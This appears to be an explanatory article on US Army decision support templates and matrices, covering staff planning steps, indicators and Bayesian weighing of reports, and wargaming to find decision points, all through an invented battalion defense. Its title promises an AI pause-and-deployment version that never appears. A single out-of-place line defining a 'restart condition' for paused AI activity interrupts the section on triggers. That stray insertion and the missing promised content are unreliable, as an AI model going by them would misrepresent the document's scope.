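# Decision support templates and matrices in military planning, and what an AI pause-and-deployment version would contain

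## What the template and the matrix are, and where they come from

A decision support template is a map, and a decision support matrix is a table. A military staff prepares them before an operation so that the commander can make the operation's main decisions in time. Both show roughly the same information: the decisions the commander will probably face, where and when each must be made, what observers must report beforehand, and what the force does after each decision. The staff keeps them in the command post during the operation. Both terms are used in US Army and Marine Corps doctrine, the services' official manuals.

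Staffs do this work in advance because military options expire. A unit needs time to pack up, drive and take new positions, and once the enemy has passed a bend in the road, any option that depended on meeting him before it is gone. According to *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022), a From the Green Notebook essay for army practitioners, the goal of a decision point is to give the commander options as events develop.

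In an invented example, a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers divided into a few companies, has to defend ground that an enemy can reach by a northern or a southern road. The commander has one company in reserve and can send it to only one of the roads. The staff estimates a 60% chance that the attack will come by the northern road and a 40% chance that it will come by the southern one, so the plan sends the reserve company north unless the commander redirects it. If those estimates are right and nobody learns anything more before the attack, there is a 40% chance that the company will be on the wrong road. The staff uses a template and a matrix to try to reduce that chance by deciding beforehand which reports would justify sending the company south and how late they can arrive.

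### The commander, the staff and the seven steps

The commander makes the decision and is responsible for the result. The staff gathers information, develops plans, makes recommendations and turns the decision into orders. A battalion's staff is divided into numbered sections, which an executive officer (XO) coordinates. The S2 (intelligence) and S3 (operations) sections do most of the work on the template and the matrix.

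Army staffs follow a procedure called the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook notice from the Army's lessons-learned center, describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking to a problem. Barton (2025), an Army major who teaches captains, regards the process in *MDMP & Risk* as primarily an exercise in mitigating risk. He complains that staffs treat its products as separate paperwork, when the products ought to describe the same few dangers in different formats.

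The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, the staff manual of 1997, has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission: a higher headquarters hands down a task, and the staff collects what it needs in order to plan.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the task demands and what it does not yet know, and the commander gives guidance.
3. Course of action development: the staff devises possible ways to carry out the mission.
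4. Course of action analysis: the staff wargames each of them against the enemy.
5. Course of action comparison: the staff sets the results side by side and recommends one.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks.
7. Orders production: the staff writes and issues the order.

A *course of action* (COA) is one possible way for either side to carry out its mission. The battalion faces two enemy COAs, the northern attack and the southern attack.

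The staff develops the template and the matrix in step 4, but the information for them comes from intelligence preparation, the study of ground and enemy that the S2 leads and that begins in mission analysis. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) divides this work into four steps of its own. The staff defines the environment in which it will operate, describes how terrain, weather and civilians affect operations there, evaluates the enemy's forces and habits, and determines the enemy's courses of action. The 60% and the 40% are the battalion S2's judgments at the end of that fourth step, since nobody has a record of past attacks to count.

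Mission analysis also produces assumptions, which the staff treats as true so that planning can continue. Barton wants the staff to list only those that pose a challenge or an opportunity. For the battalion, the assumption that matters is that the enemy will come by the northern route, and the staff estimates a 40% chance that this is false.

### From a question to a prepared action

Most of the terms are links in a chain that starts with something the commander does not know. A *priority intelligence requirement* (PIR) is a question about the enemy or the surroundings that the commander needs answered in order to decide. A *friendly force information requirement* (FFIR) is the same kind of question about the commander's own force. In doctrine, the two together make up the commander's critical information requirements. The battalion's PIR is which road the enemy will use for the main attack,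 and its FFIR is whether the reserve company can still move and fight.

The staff can't observe the enemy's intentions, so it translates the first question into places to watch and signs to look for. A *named area of interest* (NAI) is a place where what observers see, or fail to see, shows which course of action the enemy has taken. The staff looks for places where the two attacks would look different. An *indicator* is an observable sign, or its absence, that makes one enemy course of action more likely than another. For example, a stretch of the southern road might be an NAI. A long column of tanks there points to a southern attack, while an empty road at an hour when a southern attack would have filled it points to a northern one. Before the wargame starts, the S2 marks the NAIs and the expected times on a map called the *event template*, and lists the indicators for each NAI in a table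 called the *event matrix*.

In the *course-of-action wargame*, the staff plays its plan against a thinking enemy, turn by turn, to find the plan's weak points and the decisions it will require. Each decision gets a *decision point*, the point in time or space at which the commander must choose if an option is to remain open. Its position depends on *lead time*, the time from a decision to when its action takes effect. The southern option stays open only as long as the reserve company can get there before the enemy breaks through, so the commander may have to choose while the indicators still provide little evidence.

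The choice then sets off an action the staff has already prepared. Sending the company south is a *branch*, a prepared change to the current plan. A counterattack that the battalion has planned for the day after a successful defense would be a *sequel*, a prepared operation that follows the current one. A *target area of interest* (TAI) is a place where one's own force can act on the enemy effectively, such as a narrow stretch of the southern road within reach of the battalion's mortars. The same piece of ground can also be an NAI, which is a place that observers watch.

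The order of the links matters in practice. Boisselle, who trained brigades at the National Training Center, an Army exercise ground, reported in *Improving Flexibility, Command and Control With the Decision Support Matrix* that staffs there often misunderstood how PIRs lead to NAIs and decision points, and that their reconnaissance then fell out of step with the movement of the main force. His example reverses the battalion's problem. A commander is attacking and can break through enemy obstacles in either the north or the south. He asks what the obstacles consist of and which weapons cover them. The staff places NAIs over both sites and assigns observers. In the wargame, it links the NAIs to one decision, north or south, made as late as possible while still leaving time to bring everything together for the breach.

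Boisselle also quotes an older intelligence handbook for commanders, in which a decision point always has an information requirement and either an NAI or an indicator attached to it, because it depends on an enemy action. This is true for the reserve company, but the rule leaves out decisions that depend on the state of one's own forces. If the company loses half its vehicles to an air strike, the commander has to decide what to do with the reserve whatever the enemy does on either road, and the information needed for that decision is an FFIR.

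A *trigger*, which is easy to mistake for a decision point, is a condition that sets off an already ordered action without a further decision. A decision point seems better defined as a point where somebody still has to choose, whether or not the choice is part of the main plan. Barton instead assigns triggers to the main plan and defines a decision point as a deviation from it. This works for the battalion. The reserve's move north could be a trigger, ordered in advance for the moment the enemy crosses some line on the northern road, and only the move south would need the commander. But Barton's distinction fails when the plan itself includes a decision. Barton takes five common command decisions from a 2017 article by Thomas Feltey and Matthew Mattingly: committing the reserve, changing which units work together, changing a boundary between units, executing a branch or sequel, and moving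 from one phase of an operation to the next. The last of these is usually part of the plan. Boisselle's sample matrix for a breach also treats the planned breach itself as a decision.

A *restart condition* is what someone must show before a paused AI activity may resume.

### A graphic and a table

The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps defined the template and the matrix in *Operational Terms and Graphics* (1997), and Boisselle reproduces the definitions. Two Marine Corps University lessons from an online planning course, *2-19 DS Temp/Matrix* and *5-29 Decision Spt Tools*, provide present-day wording. The paraphrased definitions compare as follows.

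| | 1997 definition | As Marine Corps University teaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support template | A graphic, first used in the wargame, of decision points and projected situations: when, where and under what conditions a decision will most likely fall due | A graphic, normally from the wargame, of decision points, NAIs, TAIs and time phase lines, with whatever else the force needs to execute one specific friendly COA |
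| Decision support matrix | A list from the wargame: each decision point, its location, the criteria, the actions or options, and the unit that must act or must observe and report | A table of where and when the commander must decide if a specific action is to take place, with links to NAIs, TAIs and the critical information requirements |

Time phase lines on the map mark how far a force should have got by a given hour. The split between picture and table is the same in both columns, but the later wording adds a tie to one friendly course of action. If the commander chooses another plan, a template for holding both roads with a reserve is of little use, and the staff has to draw a new one.

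Boisselle thought the matrix was the better product when time is short. It fits on one page, a staff can correct it in pen, and leaders can clip it to their maps. The template adds another overlay to those that subordinate commanders already carry, and in his experience it became so crowded that the conditions behind each decision were hard to find. This is one trainer's judgment, with no comparison of units that used one or the other. It also gives little reason to reject a simple template like the battalion's, which would need only two roads, a few NAIs and one or two decision points.

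### Another table with the same name

"Decision support matrix" can also refer to a different table. Captain Jonathan J. Schropfer, writing in the Army's chemical corps magazine, uses the term for the weighted scoring sheet that a staff uses to compare courses of action in step 5. The U.S. Army's staff reference guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, calls that sheet a decision matrix, and using the shorter name avoids confusion.

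The weights on the scoring sheet can decide which plan wins. Suppose the battalion's staff compares a plan that keeps a reserve company with one that puts every company on the roads from the start. The reserve plan scores 2 for ability to react and 1 for simplicity, and the other plan scores 1 and 2. The reserve plan wins 5 to 4 if ability to react counts double, but loses 5 to 4 if simplicity does. Schropfer's article is about how commonly staffs get the weights wrong. In April 2016, the Army also corrected errors in its own instructions for weighting criteria, in the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

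The scoring sheet has no further use once the commander has picked a plan, because it lists no times, observers, or decisions to make during the battle. A decision support matrix, as defined in 1997, starts from the chosen plan and allows for the possibility that the enemy may not act as the plan assumes.

From the Green Notebook lists another variant, an *enemy* decision support matrix, as a companion to the event template. It is presumably a table of the choices open to the enemy commander.

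### From intelligence overlay to planning manual

The decision support template and matrix both grew out of intelligence work. In the 1980s, Army intelligence officers learned to study a battlefield through a series of map overlays, each condensing the ones before it. The event template and the decision support template came at the end of the series. The matrix of that period was based directly on the event template. Staffs made one matrix for each mobility corridor, a strip of ground open enough for a unit to move along, and wrote on it the time available to act before the enemy passed each decision point.

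By 1997 the emphasis had shifted from the intelligence section to the whole staff, and from the map study to the wargame. In May 1997 the Army replaced its 1984 staff manual, FM 101-5, and in September the two services replaced the 1985 edition of their manual of terms, FM 101-5-1. The matrix was still secondary to the template. Boisselle pointed out that FM 101-5 described the template in detail but mentioned the matrix only in passing, with no guidance on what a staff should put in it or how to lay it out. His article tried to supply that guidance. Marine Corps University now calls both products "a total staff effort" and makes the intelligence officer, the operations officer and the coordinator of fires jointly responsible for them.

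The U.S. Army has moved the planning doctrine around these templates and matrices between manuals several times, which explains why articles on the same subject cite different ones. The doctrine moved first from FM 101-5 into FM 5-0. After the 2008 edition of its main operations manual, the Army expanded FM 5-0 from planning to the whole cycle of planning, preparation, execution and assessment. It rescinded FM 5-0 in 2012, the same year it issued *The Operations Process* (2012), and from 2014 the planning chapters were in FM 6-0. *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (Stenson, 2022) reported that two doctrine writers, Doug Keeler and Will Rogers, had moved the planning material into a new FM 5-0 and added what planners needed from two narrower publications. The new manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), replaced six chapters and four appendices of FM 6-0.

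It is unclear whether the 2022 edition is still in force. Kuczynski named it as the governing doctrine in November 2023, but a source outside the Army claims it was replaced in November 2024. That claim is doubtful, though not disproved, because The Lightning Press' *Previous Editions (Limited Stock)*, a military handbook publisher's catalog page, lists a February 2025 planning handbook that is still based on the 2022 manual with its Change 1. A planner who needs the current text can check with the Army Publishing Directorate, which distributes the manuals.

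The U.S. Army's *Intelligence preparation of the battlefield/battlespace* (2014) replaced two earlier manuals and was numbered ATP 2-01.3. The Army issued a new edition in March 2019 and a first change to it in January 2021. According to a listing by the bookseller The Lightning Press, a second change followed in January 2024 under a new title, *Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment*. That is the latest version on record, though a bookseller's listing is weak evidence for it. Older articles that cite the "battlefield" title refer to the same publication.

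## Choosing what to watch and where

The S2 builds the event template and the event matrix by comparing the enemy's two possible attacks and looking for signs that would show which road the enemy is taking while the reserve company can still reach it.

### From two drawings to one map

The S2 begins by drawing each enemy course of action on a separate overlay, which the Army calls a *situation template*. The S2 lays the formation the enemy prefers when nothing is in the way over the terrain, then shifts the units to account for hills, rivers and towns. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on intelligence preparation gives the example of an enemy who likes fast roads but avoids complex terrain, and who may take a slower road if a town sits on the fast one. The S2 then thinks the attack through to its success or failure and notes where units would change formation, bring up equipment or need a decision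 from their commander.

Each drawing also needs times. The S2 takes the enemy's official rate of march, corrects it using the speeds its units have managed in the past, and draws lines across the road to show where enemy units should be at given hours. Suppose the enemy's assembly area is 30 kilometers from the southern fork, a junction on the southern road just short of a river with no usable bridge. At the official rate of 15 kilometers an hour, a column that leaves at midnight reaches the fork at 0200. If the enemy's past night marches averaged 10 kilometers an hour, it arrives at 0300. The S2 assumes the enemy can plan, issue orders and scout while its units are moving, and so allows time only for forming up, driving and closing up on arrival.

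The S2 then overlays the two drawings. Both show the same assembly area and the same road out of it, so watching there would reveal little about the route. The S2 marks a possible NAI where the drawings differ. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 34-130*, an older manual on the same process, the best candidates are places where something *must* happen if the enemy adopts a particular course of action. To bring tanks down the southern road, for example, the enemy has to cross the river, so his bridging equipment has to come up to the fork. He might also put guns on a nearby hill, but he doesn't have to, so the hill is a weaker candidate.

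An NAI can be a point, a route or an area, as long as it is big enough to contain the activity. If the S2 drew the southern NAI tightly around the junction, the enemy could park bridging trucks in a wood 300 meters away, and the observers would correctly report that the junction was empty.

The event template also shows the enemy's decision points, the places where his commander has to commit to one course of action. This enemy has to commit shortly before the northern and southern roads separate. Signs beyond that place are generally better evidence of his choice, because a commander who has only made preparations can still change his mind.

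To fill in the event matrix, the S2 restates each expected event as an indicator and takes its time from the lines on the map. The battalion's might look like this:

| NAI | Place | Indicator | Expected time | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Southern fork | Bridging equipment at or near the junction | 0200 to 0300 | Southern attack |
| 2 | Northern road, past the point where the roads separate | Column of tanks | 0200 to 0300 | Northern attack |
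| 3 | The battalion's own obstacles on the southern road | Enemy patrols inspecting or marking them | 2200 to 0200 | Southern attack |

### Signs that separate the two attacks

An army makes many of the same preparations for an attack whichever road it plans to use. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual lists some two dozen signs of an offensive, including supply trucks gathering, artillery massing and command posts moving forward. These signs help a staff tell whether an enemy is about to attack or is digging in. But the battalion already expects an attack, and it would see the same trucks and command posts before a northern attack as before a southern one, so seeing them wouldn't change the S2's estimates of 60% and 40%.

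One line on the list also gives both increased radio traffic and radio silence as possible signs of an attack. A staff can't learn much from either until it considers how often an enemy with other plans would do the same.

The same activity can become useful once the S2 ties it to a place. Suppose the northern road crosses only a shallow stream that tanks can drive through. In dry weather, bridging trucks leaving the assembly area indicate a southern attack, since the enemy doesn't need them in the north. The U.S. Army's FM 34-130 gives an example in which heavy rain would make some fordable streams impassable and increase the need for bridging. After such rain, this enemy would need bridging trucks on either road, so their departure would no longer show which attack was coming, but their presence at the southern fork still would.

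With more than two enemy courses of action, the S2 has to compare them in pairs. The 2014 edition of the U.S. Army's intelligence manual contains an event matrix for an enemy with three possible defenses. In an area defense, observers would find prepared positions, armored vehicles and engineers at NAIs 1, 2 and 3. In a forward defense, they would find the same things at NAIs 1 and 3, plus a reserve of a company or more at NAI 4. In a mobile defense, the enemy keeps fighting units and engineers away from NAIs 1, 2 and 3 and has an armored formation at NAIs 5 and 6. Engineers at NAI 1 are therefore good evidence against a mobile defense, but they don't help the S2 decide between an area defense and a forward defense.

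The mobile defense in that matrix also shows that an absence can count as a sign. An empty field is evidence only if the enemy should have reached it by then and someone was watching who could have seen him. If the southern fork is empty at 2300, three hours before any bridging truck could reach it, that is not evidence about the route.

### What a sighting is worth

Some signs are stronger evidence than others. Suppose the S2 judges that observers would report bridging equipment at the southern fork 80% of the time if the main attack is southern and 20% of the time if it is northern. They might report it before a northern attack because the enemy wants to keep a second option open or because a tired scout mistakes ordinary trucks for bridging trucks. A report is therefore four times as likely if the main attack is southern.

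In 100 nights like this one, the enemy would attack by the southern road on 40, and the observers would see bridging equipment on 32 of those. He would attack by the northern road on the other 60, and they would see it on 12. The attack would therefore be southern on 32 of the 44 nights with a sighting, so one report of bridging equipment raises the probability of a southern attack from 40% to about 73%.

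The *likelihood ratio* of a sign gives the same answer more quickly. It is how often observers would see the sign under one course of action divided by how often they would see it under the other. Here it is 80 divided by 20, or 4. The odds of a southern attack start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 2.67, which is a probability of 73%. Now suppose that the chance of enemy patrols at the southern obstacles is 60% under a southern attack and 30% under the other, and that, whichever attack is planned, patrols are equally likely on nights with and without bridging equipment. If the observers also see patrols, the odds double to 5.33, or about 84%. Artillery moving forward is 90% likely under either attack, so its ratio is 1 and seeing it leaves the odds unchanged.

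The same estimates also give the probability of a southern attack if the observers see no bridging equipment at the fork. They would see none on 8 of the 40 southern nights and 48 of the 60 northern ones, so the probability falls to 8 in 56, or about 14%.

That figure depends heavily on how well the observers can see. If fog halves their chance of a sighting under both attacks, to 40% and 10%, a sighting is still equally strong evidence, because the ratio is still 4. An empty report is much weaker evidence and lowers the probability of a southern attack only to about 31%. If nobody was watching, the probability stays at 40%. An observer who sees nothing should therefore report that, along with the hours watched and the visibility, because a staff that hears nothing can't tell whether the junction was empty or the radio was broken.

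This arithmetic, known as Bayes' rule, is an addition to doctrine. The Army's steps for making an event matrix include indicators, times and enemy decision points, but not probabilities. The closest doctrinal method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020) lists as a method for intelligence staffs. The analyst lists the enemy's possible courses of action across the top of a table and the reports down the side, marks each report as consistent or inconsistent with each course of action, and removes reports that don't help distinguish between them. A report of artillery moving forward would be removed at this step, just as it has no effect on the result under Bayes' rule. The most probable course of action is usually the one with the least evidence against it.

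The same manual describes another technique that is harder to defend, in which the analyst lists the expected signs of each scenario separately and judges the most likely scenario by how many signs have appeared. Suppose observers report bridging equipment at the fork, which points to a southern attack, and two weak signs of a northern attack, each 1.5 times as likely if the attack is northern. A count favors the northern road by two to one. But if the signs are independent and are weighted by their strength, the bridging equipment outweighs both weak signs, and the probability of a southern attack is 54%.

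The 80% and the 20% are guesses, so a commander shouldn't treat 73% as a measurement. If the S2 had chosen 70% and 30%, the same sighting would have raised the probability of an attack by the southern road only to 61%. The estimates are probably most useful before the operation, while the S2 is still choosing NAIs. Asking how often observers would see a sign if the attack came by the *other* road quickly identifies signs that aren't worth watching for.

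### Giving each place an observer and a deadline

A scout needs a more specific question than "Which road?" According to the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014), a manual on planning intelligence collection, the staff breaks each PIR into indicators and each indicator into specific questions. For NAI 1, the question might be how many bridging vehicles are within 500 meters of the southern fork between 0200 and 0300.

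The U.S. Army's 2019 manual includes a sample information collection matrix with a row for each such question. The row starts with the PIR, the indicator, the NAI, and the hours at which observation starts and stops. The next columns list every unit or sensor that could help, with a code showing whether it is the main observer, the backup, merely capable, or not tasked. The last columns link the row to a decision point and a TAI. A reader can trace a scout's task back to the commander's question.

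The U.S. Army's *Sample Collection Plan Formats and Instructions* includes an older format for special operations forces that has a sensible way of choosing observers. The planner marks everyone who could answer the question, then ranks them by location, range and the danger they would face. Suppose the battalion has two scout teams and one small drone. One team watches the southern fork and the other watches the northern road, with the drone as backup for both. The company defending the southern road can watch its own obstacles, and the mortar platoon's forward observers can back it up.

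The drone is the weak point in this arrangement because it can't watch both roads at once, and fog that blocks the scouts' view may ground it too. A backup that works differently, such as a radar or a soldier close enough to hear engines, would be less likely to fail at the same time as the main observer.

Each row also needs a deadline, after which even an accurate report is useless for that decision. The Army calls this the latest time information is of value. It depends on the distance and time from the NAI to the decision point. The S2 can enter an early estimate in the event matrix, but the staff can only set the deadline properly after the wargame, once the commander has settled which questions matter for which decisions.

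Observers work better when they know the larger question as well as their own part of it. The special operations format makes an exception for interrogators and gives them the full PIR. In its example, a planner wants reports of dead foliage because insurgents may be hiding supplies under cut branches. A prisoner from another region may never have noticed the foliage, but an interrogator who knows that the planner is looking for hidden supplies can ask a different question. Scouts arguably benefit from knowing the larger question too, since a team told only to count bridging vehicles might not report 30 tanks.

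The U.S. Army's collection manual has commanders keep PIRs few because the means of answering them are limited, and the Army's special operations format has the planner delete any indicator that answers no requirement. The same reasoning applies to NAIs, which staffs are easily tempted to add because any place on the map might show something. Suppose supply trucks are 1.2 times as likely to gather in a village before a southern attack as otherwise. Seeing them there would raise the probability of a southern attack from 40% to 44%. If the battalion has to take the scouts off the southern fork to watch the village, it gives up a sign with a ratio of 4 for one with a ratio of 1.2. The battalion could instead ask brigade to watch the village, and if the village is in a neighboring unit's area, it would have to coordinate with that unit anyway.

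### Deception and the attack nobody drew

An enemy who knows that the battalion is watching for bridging equipment can put some where the scouts will see it. The U.S. Army's FM 34-130 has the S2 consider how deception would affect the reliability of each sign, and notes that an enemy may choose his second- or third-best plan while pretending to follow the best one.

Suppose an enemy attacking by the northern road has an even chance of staging a southern feint, and observers would see bridging equipment as often during a feint as in a real southern attack. They would then see it in half of northern attacks instead of a fifth, and a sighting would raise the probability of a southern attack to only about 52%.

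The U.S. Army usually addresses this by using several indicators, and its analysis manual warns against basing an assessment on only one, partly because of deception. But a competent feint would include both patrols at the southern obstacles and bridging trucks at the fork, so the two signs would not be independent. With the same even chance of a feint, the probability of a southern attack after seeing both signs is about 54%, not the 84% from the simple calculation, and the patrols add almost nothing to the evidence from the trucks.

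A sign is more useful if the enemy would have to weaken his real attack to fake it. An enemy planning to attack in the north can send bridging trucks south with little effect on that attack, since it doesn't need them. But if he sends most of his tanks down the southern road, he won't have them for the attack in the north. This is a good reason to keep observers on NAI 2 even after several reports have pointed south.

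Signs can also depend on each other without any deception. If the bridging column uses its radios, a listening post may pick up engineer traffic from the same direction. That confirms the scouts' sighting but adds little evidence of a southern attack, because both signs came from the same column. Two reports that go back to one source have a similar problem. A checklist in the same manual has analysts check whether a report is first-, second- or third-hand and whether a different kind of source supports it.

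The hardest failure to notice is leaving out a possible enemy course of action. FM 34-130 borrows an example from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story about a British platoon guarding a river crossing in the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer gives his commander four ways the 50 British soldiers might defend the crossing. In the last, they hide in the riverbed, which "goes against every canon in British doctrine". The officer ranks this option as the least likely but includes it because it would be so dangerous to the Boers, and he asks for scouts to check the riverbed. The manual also lists reasons an enemy might do something unexpected, including desperation, audacity, ignorance of military practice and bureaucratic inefficiency.

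For the battalion, the missing drawing might be an attack on foot through the woods between the two roads. The calculation leaves no probability for it, because 60% and 40% already add up to 100%. Suppose that by 0300 observers have seen no bridging equipment at the southern fork and no tanks on the northern road. The S2 thought they would see tanks there 90% of the time in a northern attack and 10% in a southern one. The calculation gives a southern attack a probability of 60%, which looks like an ordinary result. But if the enemy were using either road, there was only about a 12% chance that both places would be empty.

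Suppose the S2 had drawn the attack through the woods and given it a 5% probability, reducing the other two to make room, and had judged that such an attack would leave both NAIs empty 90% of the time. The same empty reports would then raise its probability to 28%. That would be enough for the battalion to send the drone over the woods, or at least to ask again before moving the reserve company south.

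## Running the wargame that produces the decision points

The event template shows where the two attacks would look different. In the wargame, the staff moves both sides across a map a few hours at a time to work out what the battalion would have to change if the southern attack came.

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes two other ways for staffs to analyze a course of action. Key leaders can talk the plan through around a sketch, which is quick but yields little detail. Specialists can run a computer simulation, which yields numbers but needs tools and skills that are in short supply.

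### Setting up the game

The staff gathers its tools, lists the forces, assumptions, and known critical events and decision points, and chooses how to play and record the game. Then it plays the turns and assesses the results. The U.S. Army's 2020 guide groups the same work under fewer headings and puts guidance from the game's leader first. The most important part of that guidance is how much time the staff has.

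A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, as long again for the first turn, and about 30 minutes for each later turn. In three hours, the battalion's staff could play four or five turns of one plan. With three plans, it could play at most one turn of each in that time. A turn usually covers four to six hours of fighting for a battalion and 12 to 48 hours for a corps, a far larger force. The Army advises staffs to define each turn by clock times, because people get confused when a turn lasts for "a phase".

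The staff already has most of the tools: the map, the enemy templates, the terrain overlays, symbols for the units, and each section's record of what it has and what it needs. The tools have to match the length of the turn. If a turn covers six hours, the supply officer needs to know how much fuel the force burns in six hours.

The list of forces includes everything on either side that could affect the outcome, even enemy units outside the battalion's area. A staff plans tasks for units one level down and counts assets two levels down, so the battalion's staff gives tasks to companies and counts platoons. Barton has the staff post its critical assumptions where everyone can see them. The battalion's first assumption is that the main attack will come by the northern road.

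A critical event is a part of the operation that needs close coordination, such as a river crossing. The staff also lists the decisions it expects. Boisselle suggests that the XO or the S3 write down the typical decisions for that kind of operation beforehand, along with the enemy and friendly conditions each usually requires. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions*, a post with lessons from the National Training Center, recommends that the commander name likely decisions even earlier, in the first planning guidance, before the staff has developed any courses of action, so that nobody forgets them when time runs short. The battalion's commander would include the decision to commit the reserve.

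The staff then chooses one of three methods, which differ in how they divide the map.

| Method | What the staff plays | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Belt | A strip across the whole width of the area, with every force that affects events in it | Phased operations, ground that ridges or rivers cut into strips, or an enemy who comes in successive lines |
| Avenue-in-depth | One route from end to end, then the next, starting with the most important | Attacks, or a defense in which terrain keeps units from helping each other |
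| Box | One critical place, such as a crossing site or a landing zone | Planning in a hurry |

If the staff wargames a belt that crosses both of the battalion's roads, it can put the reserve company in only one place at a time. The avenue-in-depth method also seems to fit the two roads, but the staff could play the northern road with the company in the north, then the southern road with the company in the south, and conclude that the battalion can hold both. A box around the southern river crossing would be quicker, but the staff would have to assume the company's starting location, which it should be using the game to decide.

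The staff can record the wargame in a *synchronization matrix*, a table with a row for each unit or staff function and a column for each move in each turn. Filling it in beforehand saves time, but one change to the plan can then make a dozen cells wrong. The staff can instead use *sketch notes*, with one worksheet for each critical event. Each worksheet lists the moves, the forces, the time needed and any decision, and has a number that matches a spot on the map.

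### Who plays and who keeps the record

The executive officer (XO) usually runs a battalion's wargame, though a lead planner can do it. The intelligence officer (S2) plays the enemy. The other officers speak for the units and capabilities they know best, though the U.S. Army prefers that a unit's own planner or liaison officer speak for it if one is present. Each speaker gives the unit's task, its purpose, what it does during the turn, the orders it issues and the reports it sends. Speakers can answer "no change," which saves a lot of time.

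In Boisselle's version, the XO also fills in a blank decision support matrix as decisions come up. After each critical event, the XO reviews the decision that led to it and the friendly conditions that decision required. When the game ends, the staff immediately copies the matrix so that the XO, the S3 and the commander can check it.

In a small headquarters, the XO may have to keep time, judge the results of fights and write the matrix at the same time. A separate facilitator, which the Army suggests, would help, as would a recorder who collects a written note from each speaker. The XO could then write only the rows for decisions. It seems sensible for the XO to keep that job, because the person who judges that a plan has failed is well placed to write down what the commander would have needed to know.

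### One turn, played twice

A turn has three moves, which the Army calls action, reaction and counteraction. The side with the initiative, normally the attacker, moves first, the other side responds, and the first side adjusts. The game's leader judges what happened, often with a calculator that compares the two sides' combat power and estimates casualties. The leader uses their own judgment to account for morale and weather.

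The battalion is defending, so the enemy moves first. Suppose one company holds each road and the reserve company waits behind them. The order's trigger for moving the reserve north is enemy vehicles crossing a certain line on the northern road. The staff plays the turn from midnight to 0400 twice, first with the assumption about the northern road true and then with it false.

| Move | Main attack in the north | Main attack in the south |
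|---|---|---|
| Enemy action | A column of tanks crosses the line on the northern road | A few vehicles cross the line on the northern road, while bridging trucks and tanks drive to the southern fork |
| Battalion's reaction | The trigger sends the reserve north | The trigger sends the reserve north |
| Enemy counteraction | The tanks press on with artillery support | The enemy bridges the river and attacks the southern company |
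| XO's judgment | Two companies hold the northern road | The southern company is alone and will probably break before the reserve can return |

Barton's procedure keeps the staff from stopping after the first play, when the plan looks sound. At the end of each turn, the staff asks whether any of its critical assumptions matters at that point in the battle. The one about the northern road does, because the staff has just moved the reserve based on it. The staff therefore replays the turn with that assumption false and finds that, under its own order, a few scout vehicles can send the battalion's only reserve to the wrong road.

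Barton also has the staff post the five common command decisions and compare the problem with them. The battalion's staff would probably go through the list like this. Committing the reserve applies, because the company could have gone south. Moving the boundary between the two forward companies would give one of them more ground to defend but no more soldiers. Changing which units work together might help if the northern company could lend a platoon, but the platoon would leave a position the enemy might still attack. It is too early to move to the next phase. Executing a branch is the same choice as committing the reserve, because the branch is to send the company south.

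Barton took the list from Feltey and Mattingly's 2017 article in *Armor* magazine, but it may have appeared earlier. According to The Company Leader, the five decisions emerged from many repetitions of simulated battles and had already appeared in doctrine and officer education. By 2020 the U.S. Army's staff guide listed all five first among 13 examples, which also include a change of mission, a high-risk operation and the use of anything irreplaceable. The shorter list is easier to use in a crowded room, but a staff that relied on it alone could miss a decision to fire the last of some scarce ammunition.

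### Recognizing a decision point

Most problems that come up in a wargame are not decision points. The Army reserves the term *key decision* for a choice that only the commander can make, because of the risk, the forces involved or the commander's own guidance. Sending the battalion's reserve south clearly qualifies, because it is the only reserve and moving it would mean accepting danger on the other road.

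The commander also needs a real alternative. If the southern bridge site were too far away for the company to reach in time, the staff would have found a weakness in the plan and would fix it by starting with more forces in the south. The alternative must also be available only for a limited time. If the company could go south equally well at any hour of the night, the commander could wait for certainty. The staff marks a provisional decision time during play, then calculates the actual time afterward from distances and speeds.

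Finally, the choice must require judgment when the time comes. If a tank column on the northern road would always justify sending the reserve north, the staff can keep that move as a trigger, but should rewrite it so that a few vehicles don't set it off. The southern move does require judgment, because the commander may have to weigh a report of bridging trucks against the possibility of a feint. The XO therefore enters it in the matrix as a decision, with bridging equipment at the southern fork as an enemy condition and a reserve company that can move and fight as a friendly one.

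Some failed assumptions improve the plan without creating a decision point. Barton expects this and treats the added detail as a proper result of the review. Suppose the staff has assumed the track to the south will bear the reserve's heavy vehicles. If it might not, engineers can repair it the day before, so the commander has nothing to decide that night.

Barton's example matrix has an extra column on the left for the assumption behind each decision. He would remove this column before publication, which keeps the published sheet short, but the staff has a good reason to keep it in the working copy. Anyone who later learns that an assumption was false could immediately find the affected decisions.

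The decision points also depend on the level of command. Whether to commit the battalion's reserve is a key decision for the battalion, but the brigade above it may not list it. In the same attack, the brigade commander might instead have to decide, for example, whether to shift the boundary between two battalions.

### What has to be ready

Once the staff has found the southern option, it should play the turn again with the reserve moving south. This time the supply officer might point out that the fuel trucks are parked on the only track. Someone has to move them before the company can use the option, so the staff has found another friendly condition.

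Staffs often miss conditions like this, according to *Defining Conditions for Success* (Bies, 2024), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned and based on exercises at the National Training Center. Commanders there constantly hear that they must "set conditions" before acting, but Bies found that the manuals don't explain how to define those conditions. He argues that staffs should define them during the wargame, one staff function at a time, including intelligence, fires, supply and protection as well as troop movement.

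His best evidence is a small test during an armored brigade's exercise. An officer in a battalion command post and the leader of the battalion's mortar platoon separately wrote down what it meant for the mortars to be "in position, ready to fire". Their answers differed, and both left out conditions that belonged to other parts of the staff: whether the platoon had the right mix of ammunition, whether a resupply was standing by, and whether the airspace was clear. The test shows how a command post could misunderstand a correct radio report, though two people are too few to show how common the problem is.

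The same phrase matters to the battalion. If the mortars are to cover the southern road while the reserve moves, "ready" has to include being within range of the southern TAI and having enough ammunition left after any fighting in the north. The supply officer would probably think of the ammunition even if the S3 did not.

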